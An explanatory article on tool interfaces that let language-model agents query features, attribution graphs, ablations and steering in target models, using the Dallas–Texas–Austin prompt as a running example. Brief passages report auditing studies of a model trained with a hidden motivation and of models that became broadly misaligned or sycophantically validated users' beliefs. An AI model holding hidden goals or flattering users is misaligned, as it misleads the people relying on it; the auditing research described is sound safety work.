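# Tool interfaces that let language-model agents query features, attribution graphs and interventions

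## What the agent, the target model and the tools are

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. At first, researchers studied language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by hand. They looked at which parts of a model responded to which texts, guessed what a part was for, and ran an experiment to check the guess. They now give a growing share of this work to other AI models, which look up information and run experiments by calling software functions. These functions, along with what each accepts and returns, make up the tool interface.

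The *target model* is the model whose internals or behaviour are under study. The *investigator agent* is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and writes conclusions about the target.

The example here is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, seems to take two steps, linked by Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt to introduce its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers correctly. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Google's much smaller Gemma-2 2B also answers a nearly identical prompt correctly. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring model internals, demonstrates its graph viewer with the same question.

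### From activations to features

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token position. The activations at "Dallas" presumably carry information about a city in Texas, but nobody can tell that from the raw numbers.

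A single neuron contributes one number to the model's activations, and many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the field turned to *features*. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, meaning a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers, that tends to be active on one recognisable kind of input. A Texas feature might be active on "Houston", "Lone Star State" and, in the running example, "Dallas". Features come without names, so a person or a model reads the *top-activating examples*, the stored text passages on which the feature was most active, and writes a short label. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own labels are very rough. Raw neurons also remain in use, and Neuronpedia's latest release, in November 2026, covers 8.6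 million of them in nine models.

Researchers usually find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The sum is h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where h is the activation, each d is a fixed direction from the dictionary, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so perhaps a few dozen features are active at "Dallas". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point to unpredictable gaps in what SAE features cover, and Barez and colleagues add that many extracted features may play no causal part in what the model does.

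An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but not how features in one layer give rise to features in the next. Researchers use a *transcoder* for that. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A transcoder is a sparse feature network that learns to reproduce what the MLP computes, so it can replace the MLP and link features across layers. Researchers can then measure how much a "Dallas" feature in an early layer contributes to a "Texas" feature in a later one.

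Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one, with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With their largest transcoder substituted in, an 18-layer research model gave the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

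### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* describes a model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens and the possible outputs, and its edges estimate how much one node contributed to another. The graph also has error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" feed features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to feed a group of features that promotes the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

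That description greatly simplifies the graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 1,182 features above its influence threshold for the Dallas prompt on Gemma, while the version that a person curated on Neuronpedia has 22, sorted into five named groups. Selecting and grouping features this way is slow for a person, and it is much of what an investigator agent has to do with a graph.

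A graph is also only a hypothesis about the target, because it describes a version of the model in which transcoders replace the MLPs. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Steering, ablation and activation patching

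An investigator tests a hypothesis about the target model by changing something inside it and observing the output. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations during a run. If adding a "California" direction while the model processes the Dallas prompt makes Sacramento a more likely answer, the direction has some influence on which state's capital the model names.

*Ablation* means removing a feature or component, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin", then removing the Texas features should make "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention, setting features to a negative multiple of their original value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Claude named other state capitals.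 When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

*Activation patching* means replacing an activation with the one recorded on a different prompt, to test what that activation causes. Here, the natural choice for the other prompt is the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues ran a version of this with features instead of whole activations. They turned down the Texas group and turned on the California features they had found on the Oakland prompt, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence for the middle step than anything in the graph, because it confirmed the graph's prediction of a change in the original model's output.

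Effects on other features are weaker evidence than effects on the target model's final output. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the output because, with the method they used, features before a certain layer are bound to respond as the graph predicts, whatever the target model does. An agent that receives only feature values after an ablation can easily mistake this guaranteed agreement for confirmation.

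### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot run an ablation by itself. Before an investigation starts, the surrounding program gives the agent a *tool schema* for each tool, which lists its name, description, arguments and return format. To use a tool, the agent writes a *tool call*, a structured request with the function's name and arguments. Outside software runs the function and returns the result as text. This text enters the agent's context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time. The agent then either writes another call or gives its final answer.

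Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model sees only a tool's schema and result, never its code. The agent therefore relies heavily on a few lines of description to interpret what the tool returns. If an ablation tool sets features to their average and the schema omits that detail, an agent that assumes they were set to zero will misread every result.

In this example, an agent has to find out whether Gemma-2 2B uses Texas as an intermediate step in producing "Austin". The calls and figures in the table are invented.

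| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| `graph_inputs(graph="dallas-01", node="Austin", top=3)` | Feature 18/401, +5.2; feature 14/87, +4.6; feature 3/950, +1.1 |
| `get_feature(layer=14, index=87)` | Label: "Texas". Top passages mention Houston, the Texas legislature and El Paso |
| `ablate(prompt="dallas-01", layer=14, index=87, value=0)` | "Austin" falls from 44% to 19% and is still the likeliest next token |

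After the second call, the agent has a strong edge and a plausible label but has not tested anything. The third call supports the guess, but not cleanly. "Austin" loses more than half its probability but remains the top prediction, so either other features also represent Texas or the model has a second route to the answer. A careful agent would next ablate several Texas features together and, separately, an unrelated feature for comparison.

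A *scaffolded tool* does some steps that the agent would otherwise do itself. It might, for example, have a second model write many varied test inputs for a feature. Other tools return prose. An *activation oracle* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025) is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers ordinary questions about them, such as which state the Dallas prompt concerns. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in text without needing a question. It is trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

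Prose output is easy for an agent to use but hard to check. An activation oracle may simply reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes as a problem when evaluating oracles. Natural-language autoencoders sometimes produce details that are not in the text.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent program discover and call tools on a separate server. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A laboratory can put its feature lookup and ablation code on an MCP server, and any compatible agent program can then list the tools and use them. The July 2026 revision of the protocol has no built-in memory of earlier calls (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), so a server that builds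 an attribution graph has to return an identifier, such as "dallas-01" in the table, which the agent includes in each later call that uses the graph.

### From labels to agents

Automated interpretability began with labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons from fixed examples of text. The vast majority scored poorly, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little causal effect. A model that works only from fixed examples cannot improve its labels by testing them on new inputs. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent for vision models that can run such tests. It writes short programs to fetch,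 generate and edit images, then measures how a neuron responds. Its descriptions predicted neuron behaviour better than those of an earlier labelling method and often about as well as those of human experts, but people still had to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions drawn on small samples. Researchers later gave agents tools for looking inside language models. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle with auditing agents that had five such tools, including SAEs and steering. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents natural-language autoencoders, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to describe and group the features in Gemma's graphs for 100 questions about capitals.

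### Accuracy, cost and premature stopping

Accuracy is how often the agent's conclusion is right. To measure it, researchers must already know the target's secret, so they often train one into the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with a natural-language autoencoder uncovered the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts. Auditors without one did so in under 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. A tool's *uplift* is how much more often an agent succeeds with the tool than without it. Here the uplift was large in relative terms, but most attempts still failed. A tool can also return the right evidence without improving the agent's performance, which is called the *tool-to-agent gap*.

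Each tool call uses tokens that the agent reads and writes, computing time on the target, and computing time for any models that run inside the tool. The amounts vary widely between tools. Looking up a stored label takes almost no computation, whereas a natural-language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run one over every token of a long transcript.

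*Premature stopping* means ending an investigation with a conclusion that the agent could have tested but did not. An agent that reported "the model goes by way of Texas" after the second call in the table would be stopping prematurely, though its report would look accurate if the guess happened to be true. An agent's instructions may do little to prevent this. In *AnyBottle* (2026), which runs MAIA on image features, the agent is instructed to stop writing code "when confident", and the software prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. Neither rule requires it to have tried an input that could prove its label wrong.

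## Looking up a feature's stored record

When an agent asks what feature 87 in layer 14 responds to, the tool can usually fetch a saved record, which includes the feature's label and top-activating examples, without running the target model. This lookup takes the least compute of any call an investigator agent can make, and it is often the agent's first. But the record describes the feature on texts somebody chose earlier, so the agent has to judge how far it applies to the prompt under study.

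### What a record contains

Feature 5943 in layer 21 of Gemma-2 2B, for example, belongs to the same set of transcoder features used in the Dallas graph in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*. An agent might fetch its record with `get_feature(model="gemma-2-2b", source="21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k", index="5943")`. The table lists the fields in Neuronpedia's record, with a rough estimate of the tokens each adds to the agent's context. The last two rows are alternative ways of returning the example passages.

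| Field | Content | Tokens (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Model, source and index | 25 |
| Labels | "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code"; "cities" | 40 |
| Activation density | 3.179% | 10 |
| Ten promoted tokens, with scores | Nairobi 0.91, London 0.88, Dublin 0.88, Sydney 0.87 and six more cities | 80 |
| Ten suppressed tokens, with scores | InputDecoration −0.50, BeforeClass −0.48 and eight more | 90 |
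| Examples, short form | Ten passages of 24 tokens, strongest token marked | 350 |
| Examples, full form | Twenty passages of 128 tokens, with an activation for every token | 13,000 |

The example passages take up nearly all of a record's tokens. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* specifies a file format in which each example is a list of tokens and an equally long list of activations. With quotation marks and commas, the first list takes about three tokens per entry. The second takes at least two per entry, although most entries are zero. A tool that returns this format unchanged uses about twenty times as many tokens as one that returns only the words around the peak activation.

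The label is a language model's guess from a small sample, and the two labels for feature 5943 come from two labelling methods. According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, the older method gives the labelling model the passages and their activations. The newer one adds the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that come right after each peak. With ten city names in its input, the labelling model produced "cities". For another feature, the older method gave "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing the labelling, while the newer one gave "say 8" because the next token was always an 8. The newer method relies more on short lists than on whole passages, and Lin expects it to do worse on patterns that stretch over longer text. Some labels on Neuronpedia also have a score of up to 100, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, but many have none.

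A feature's top-activating examples show what activates it only within the collection of text that was run through the model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma-2 9B in pieces of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in each layer's 131,000-feature SAE never activated, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. An empty list may therefore mean only that the collection lacks the right kind of text, so a tool should return the collection's name and size along with the examples.

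Density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. This record is based on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so a density of 3.179% means the feature is active on roughly 100,000 tokens, or one in 31. City names are surely rarer than that in general text. Either "cities" describes only the strongest activations, or the feature is weakly active in many places where a city could come next. Density alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it takes only ten tokens to report and gives an agent good reason to doubt a narrow label.

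The promoted and suppressed tokens come from comparing the feature's direction with the direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. They estimate the feature's direct effect on the next token and omit its effects through later layers. The list for feature 5943 is coherent. For feature 11099 in the same layer, one of Neuronpedia's three competing labels is "Dallas", but the promoted tokens are Arabic strings and programming terms such as "MemoryWarning", so an agent can't learn anything about Dallas from them.

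Sometimes the suppressed tokens matter most. Neuronpedia's record for feature 10228 in layer 24 has the label "Towns and areas", and its promoted tokens are noise. The token " city" tops the suppressed list with a score of −3.05, followed by capitalised, plural and Spanish forms of the word. The feature's direct effect is to make "city" less likely, perhaps because the text is about a place that isn't a city. According to the settings in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, the method that produced the label shows the labelling model only the top ten promoted tokens, so the label was unlikely to reflect this effect. An interface that drops the suppressed tokens to save 90 tokens would also hide it from the agent.

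### Neuronpedia's feature and search calls

Neuronpedia's Python library can fetch a record in one line of code, given the model, source and index. The source is a name such as "3-gemmascope-att-16k", which gives the layer, the family of features, the part of the network and the number of features. The index is a string that currently always contains an integer, though this may change. Anyone can get the same record as structured data by adding "/api/feature/" to the address of the feature's page.

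An agent can easily look up a feature with the wrong identifier. A graph that uses Neuronpedia's feature pages must combine a feature's layer l and index i into a single node number, (l + i)(l + i + 1)/2 + i, so feature 5943 in layer 21 becomes 17793573. An agent that copies this number into the index field will not retrieve the feature, so the graph tool should return the layer and index separately.

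The agent needs to know which feature to look up, and it can search in two ways. The first is by meaning. Neuronpedia compares a query with the text of the labels and returns the closest matches. This is quick, but it rarely finds a feature with a bad label. For example, feature 11099 has three labels, one of which is "technical terms and jargon". If that were the only one in the index, a search for "Dallas" could miss the feature.

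The second way is to run a text through the target and return the features that were most active. Neuronpedia sorts these by their highest activation unless the user picks particular tokens, in which case it sums the activations on those tokens. It can also restrict the results to chosen layers. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) introduced a newer call that returns the top features for each token separately and can hide features that are active too often. It covers only one source at a time, so an agent has to call it 26 times to search every layer of Gemma-2 2B. The frequency filter can also hide features the user is looking for. Lin had to raise the threshold to find a feature for words starting with "z", because a general feature like that is active on more text than one for "zebra".

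This second kind of search runs the target model on Neuronpedia's machines. So do the other calls that need the model, including the one that returns a single feature's activations on a new text. Neuronpedia advertises all of this in its *Introduction* as needing no setup or GPU.

Neuronpedia limits how often each user may call it. In a June 2025 post, Lin gives no figure for the default limit but says that researchers can email to get a higher one free for a set period. Lin also reports a record of 100,000 calls in a day across the whole platform. An agent that looked up all 1,182 features from the Dallas prompt, and did the same for other graphs of that size, would pass that record on its 85th graph. As an alternative, Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers bulk downloads for some SAEs, partly to reduce the load on its servers.

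Neuronpedia's coverage is broad but limited to models with public weights, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The site reports 50 million searchable features and vectors, and one of its posts from January 2026 reported more than 64 million for the Gemma 3 models alone, some of them not yet labeled. Neuronpedia doesn't cover privately fine-tuned models. An agent studying one could use the records of the public model it came from, but fine-tuning may have changed when a feature is active and what it does.

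A local server avoids these limits. In *automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an MCP server on their own cache of activations from 30 million tokens, for one 16,000-feature SAE on Gemma-2 2B. That is nearly ten times the text behind the Neuronpedia records above, and their agent could request passages from any part of a feature's activation range. However, the cache covered only one layer of one small model, and they had to collect the activations first. A laboratory can also combine the two approaches by downloading the records it needs and running Neuronpedia's open-source inference server, which accepts Neuronpedia's own calls for activations, steering and similar features.

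### Which passages to return

Returning only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to mislead an agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the pattern often looks clean at the top of a feature's activation range, but more than 98% of its activations fall in the lower part, which is much noisier.

Sampling more widely helps with this but can make labels too broad. Paulo and colleagues gave a labelling model 40 passages of 32 tokens per feature and varied how they picked them. Labels based only on the passages that activated the feature most strongly were concise and specific but missed the rest of the activation range. Labels from random passages covered more cases, but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. Passages drawn evenly from each tenth of the range sometimes gave labels so broad that they meant little.

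Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent quantile samples, random passages and semantically similar passages as well as the strongest-activating ones, and report that this variety kept it from focusing too much on patterns that appear only in the strongest passages. However, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% over 27 features, against 83.8% for Delphi, an open-source library that writes a label in one pass from a fixed set of passages. The scoring method may partly explain the lower average, since two of its three parts favor labels that another model can apply easily. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% at predicting which sentences activate it. A human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%, although the researchers considered it more accurate.

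On this evidence, a mixed sample is the safer default, with each passage marked with its activation strength. The agent can then tell the peak pattern from the weaker ones and say which its conclusion is about. Returning the passages unmarked makes the overly broad labels that Paulo and colleagues saw more likely.

### Ranking features for a prompt

A search on the Dallas prompt returns far more features than an agent can read, so the order matters. The simplest order is by activation size, which requires only one run of the target model, but size is a poor guide to relevance. When Neuronpedia searched a sentence about Dickens and sorted by the tokens "Great Expectations", the first result was a feature that is active on the word "Great".

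One correction that takes little compute uses the density from the stored record. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) ranks SAE features by c × log(1/f), where c is the feature's activation and f is how often it is active in general. It also fills its list first with features active on fewer than 1% of tokens. Under the 1% rule, the Dallas feature, with a density of 0.772%, would be listed before the "cities" feature, with a density of 3.179%, whatever their activations.

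Neither ranking takes account of the output. OpenAI's Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank by estimated effect instead. Ideally they would ablate each feature in turn, setting it to its average, and measure how much less likely the model's actual completion became. With 2 million features that would take 2 million runs. They approximate the result for all features at once from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each activation would change the loss (the loss is lower when the completion is more likely). For a feature with direction d at one token, the estimate is

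δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The second factor measures how far the feature is above its usual level, and the first measures how much the output depends on it. A feature needs both to rank high.

Ranking features by activation and by attribution can give different results, as these invented numbers for the Dallas prompt show. Suppose a feature for the beginning of a text has a value of 60, against an average of 58, and a gradient of −0.01. Its estimate is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. A Texas feature has a value of 12, an average of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.1, so its estimate is 0.1 × 11.5 = 1.15. The Texas feature therefore ranks first by attribution, although it ranks second by activation. Its estimate predicts that removing it would cut the probability of "Austin" to about a third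 of its original value, since e to the power −1.15 is 0.32.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing then took the difference in this estimate between completions that showed an unwanted behaviour and completions of the same prompt that did not. One test used 35 pairs of completions and a model that had become more broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. Another used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both tests, they compared the 100 features with the largest attribution difference to the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the results. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average effect across that group was larger.

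This supports attribution, though the activation ranking that attribution beat compared two models rather than sorting one prompt's features by activation size. The gradient estimate is also poor where the output is a strongly nonlinear function of the feature. If the output has already levelled off, the gradient is near zero and an important feature can look irrelevant.

An activation search needs only a prompt, but an attribution search also needs a completion to explain, preferably one the target model produced, and ideally a second completion for contrast. Attribution requires a backward pass through the target, so its results cannot be read from a stored record. A tool could offer ranking by activation or by attribution through a single argument, and its schema should state the default, because an agent will otherwise tend to read the first result as the most important.

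### When the label is wrong

A label takes perhaps 15 tokens, and a short record with passages takes about 600. For the 1,182 features of the Dallas prompt, the labels would take roughly 18,000 tokens and the records 700,000. An agent can't read passages for a whole graph, so it has to rely partly on labels, and these are often wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for 50 features by hand and judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was really about the next token, three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong. The sample is small and the criteria were their own. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their labelling costs $200 per million features, a budget too small to check each label.

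The error from a misleading label grows with each later step. Suppose the agent sorts the features in the Dallas graph into groups by label and then ablates the "Dallas" group. If feature 11099 is labeled "technical terms and jargon", the agent leaves it out. The ablation then removes only part of the Dallas signal, the probability of "Austin" falls less than it should, and the agent concludes that the model has a second route to the answer. Every call worked correctly, and nothing in the later results shows that the label caused the mistake.

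Labels are good for narrowing down the features, but the agent should read passages for any feature its conclusion depends on. The tool can make this easier by returning all the labels, each with the method that produced it. Feature 11099, for example, has three labels that disagree, and an agent that saw only a default label would miss that warning. The method matters because Neuronpedia's graphs mix labels from different methods. Lin ran the newer method only for layers 16 to 25, so labels from earlier layers may be of a different kind.

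### Retrieval without labels

An interface can also leave out features and labels and let the agent search stored activations directly. Balasubramanian and Feizi built HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing) to find out whether trained tools, such as SAEs and activation oracles, find anything that an agent could not find by searching the raw data. They describe those tools as a lossy database, meaning that training compresses a large collection of activations and loses some of the information.

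HARP keeps the collection uncompressed. The researchers ran about 3,900 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, through Gemma-2 9B. For every token they stored the activation at one layer and a snippet of the surrounding text with the token marked, which gave 26 million pairs for each layer. They subtracted the average activation from each one, because otherwise a search mostly returns generic neighbours. At two bytes per number, the activations of one layer take up roughly 190 gigabytes.

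A query takes an activation and returns the stored activations most similar to it, usually ten, each with its snippet. Before searching, the tool removes from the query the ten directions in which activations vary most, since these carry little content, and it can skip punctuation and common words. The agent sees the snippets but not the activations' numerical values. Each activation gets a short name such as "0" or "1", which the agent uses in later calls, for example to average several activations into one direction for a concept. Other tools subtract a direction from the activation under study, or run sentences written by the agent through the target model.

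To find the concepts in an activation, the agent searches, identifies a theme in the snippets, builds a direction for it, subtracts that direction and searches again. If the theme is gone from the new results, the agent accepts the concept and looks for the next. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, never sees the original text. It is instructed to return a fixed number of concepts and to accept a best effort when the check fails, so the final list can include concepts that failed the check.

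Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a public SAE for the same model and with the activation oracle of Karvonen and colleagues. To test concept discovery, they averaged the activations over each of 200 summaries of US Congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia paragraphs, then asked each method for five concepts. As judged by GPT-5-mini, HARP covered 1.9 times as much of the content as the SAE and 1.6 times as much as the oracle. On the bills, HARP outperformed the others only after the researchers added some legal documents to its database, which had contained very few. They present this as an advantage of retrieval, since an SAE would need retraining, but the other methods were not adapted to the task in this way.

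The table gives the other results. AUC is the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Hard negatives are texts on a related topic that don't contain the concept.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| Detecting a concept, hard negatives only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
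| Guessing a secret word a model hints at | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the gender a model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |
| Steering towards a concept (0 to 2) | 0.20 | not tested | 0.02 |

The results for detection, steering and gender provide little evidence about retrieval, because for these tasks the agent wrote pairs of sentences with and without the concept and took the difference between their activations, an old technique that needs no database. The cleanest evidence comes from the secret-word test, where the agent made a single search and named the theme of the ten snippets. It scored close to a trained oracle, but still below it. The score also counts related guesses, such as "fire" for "flame".

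The SAE's detection result also suggests that feature labels can be unreliable. The benchmark takes each of its ten concepts from the label of one SAE feature, and the researchers scored the SAE using that same feature, yet it reached only 0.704. Either the feature does not respond reliably to what its label describes, or the label describes the feature poorly. In both cases, an agent that searches by label can retrieve a feature that doesn't reliably detect the concept it searched for.

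HARP can only find concepts that correspond to a direction or a small group of directions at one layer, so it cannot find computations that run across several layers. Each question also takes several calls to a language model, up to 25 rounds for concept discovery, while an SAE or an oracle needs a single pass. The researchers warn the agent in its instructions that the ten snippets are sometimes near-copies from the same document, in which case a theme that seems to recur ten times has been found only once.

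## Testing a feature on new text

An agent can check a stored label by writing text that should activate the feature and running it through the target model. Labels often fail this check. In one case from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia labeled a feature as web development instructions, but text written from that label did not activate it. The feature responded to something much narrower, the Dart programming language and its libraries. In another case, the label was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

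### What a test call takes and returns

The agent sends one or more texts with a feature's identifier, and software outside the agent runs the target model on each text and returns the feature's activations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can find the right feature for a concept, lets the agent send up to 64 of its own texts per request. The request returns either the most active features or the ones the agent names, with each feature's activation and its rank in the full dictionary.

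An activation is hard to interpret without the feature's usual peak, since a value of 15 is strong for a feature whose stored passages peak at 20 but weak for one whose passages peak at 90. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a text as a success if its strongest token exceeds half the highest activation in the feature's ten top passages. A tool that reports only whether a text passes such a threshold hides near misses, so it should also return the raw value and the feature's usual peak.

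The agent also needs to know which tokens the feature was active on. Han and colleagues describe a feature for "sudden" and "suddenly" that also responds to the comma and the verb after the word. If the tool returns only one number per text, an agent could mistake this spillover for a second meaning.

### Four tests of one feature

The agent can choose its texts in four ways, and Parkhamchuk and Payne combine all four in one tool, `verify_hypothesis`. The table uses feature 5125 in layer 11 of Gemma-2 2B to show what each one adds. Neuronpedia labels this feature as responding to thread synchronisation, especially locks. A lock stops two threads, or strands of a program, from using the same thing at once. The results in the table are based on Han and colleagues' findings, except for the matched pair, which is invented.

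| Test | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Python code with an `RLock`; C++ code with a `mutex` | Active |
| Negative | "He turned the lock on the door." | Inactive |
| Matched pair | `lock.acquire()` and `camera.acquire()` | Active on the first only |
| Break test | An ordinary sentence containing "Sherlock" | Inactive |

The positive test shows that the word "lock" isn't necessary, since the feature also responds to "mutex". It can't show that the label is too narrow, because a feature that responded to all code would give the same result.

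The negative test shows that the word isn't sufficient to activate the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent used the same method on a feature that seemed to be about video. The agent wrote sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature, and concluded that the pattern was recorded evidence.

The positive and negative texts still differ in many ways, because some are code and the other is prose. The matched pair differs by only one word, so the difference in activation must come from that word, which rules out a general code feature.

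For the break test, the agent looks for an input on which its current label would be wrong. "Sherlock" is a fairly easy test of whether the feature responds to the letters "lock". An English sentence about two threads waiting for each other would be a harder test, because it has the meaning without the code. If it activated the feature, a label that mentioned only code would be too narrow.

### Detection and fuzzing scores

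With these tests, an agent can check whether a label holds for particular sentences. To compare labels across many features, researchers usually use *detection* and *fuzzing* scores. For detection, a second model is given the label and a mix of stored passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. For fuzzing, the model is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Both scores measure accuracy, and guessing gives about 50% when half the passages activate the feature.

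The choice of non-activating passages affects how hard the task is. Random passages are easy to reject, so even a vague label can score well. The Delphi library can instead select passages close in meaning to the activating ones, according to its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how stable the scores are. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 means all of it and 0 none. When they reworded the labels, detection gave 0.82 and 0.93 on their two models, but fuzzing gave only 0.24 and 0.27. When they drew a new random sample of passages, detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07. Average scores over many features were much steadier than scores for single features.

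### The SPAR agent

Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety research mentoring programme. They judged 19 of 50 Delphi labels to be failures, then gave the agent tools for each type of failure.

| Problem with the label | Tools | What they give the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | `verify_hypothesis`, `get_quantile_examples`, `get_non_activating_examples` | Activations on new text, passages from the whole activation range, passages that do not activate the feature |
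| Describes the input when the feature is about the next token | `latent_info`, `steer_generation` | Promoted tokens, and text generated with the feature turned up or down |
| Factually wrong | `score_explanation` | Scores for a draft label |
| Hard to read | `remember_insight`, `recall_insights` | Notes saved earlier in the run |

They considered giving the agent a notebook in which it could write any code, but chose fixed tools because they expected code to be slower and more expensive, and because separate calls leave a transcript that a person can follow. They did not test the notebook. Even with fixed tools, each feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70, so labelling all of the roughly 16,000 features in their SAE would cost about $6,000 to $28,000.

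The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which also produced and scored all the labels except the human ones. The researchers compared the agent's labels with Delphi's one-shot labels and with labels from human interpretability experts, who could test prompts and steer on Neuronpedia. The table gives averages over 27 features. The embedding score compares the label's meaning with that of the passages.

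| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent did about as well as a method that runs no tests. The experts, who had the most freedom to investigate, did much worse. Nearly all of the gap comes from the detection and fuzzing scores, since the embedding scores barely differ.

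The agent rarely called `steer_generation` because detection and fuzzing only test a label against input passages. The researchers built the tool for features that are better described by what the model writes next than by what it has just read. They estimate that about 15% of features are like this and that all the automated methods mislabel them. The tool looks for a useful steering strength, usually 2 to 3, since higher values produced gibberish. For feature 11, a human expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications, and this label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's label, which described the input, scored 85.5%.

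The experts' careful labels scored badly because they covered edge cases and stated clear limits. The scoring model had to apply those qualifications to each passage and often made mistakes. In the clearest case, Feature 7, the experts' label described grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. It predicted activations accurately when the researchers tested it by hand, but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, well below chance.

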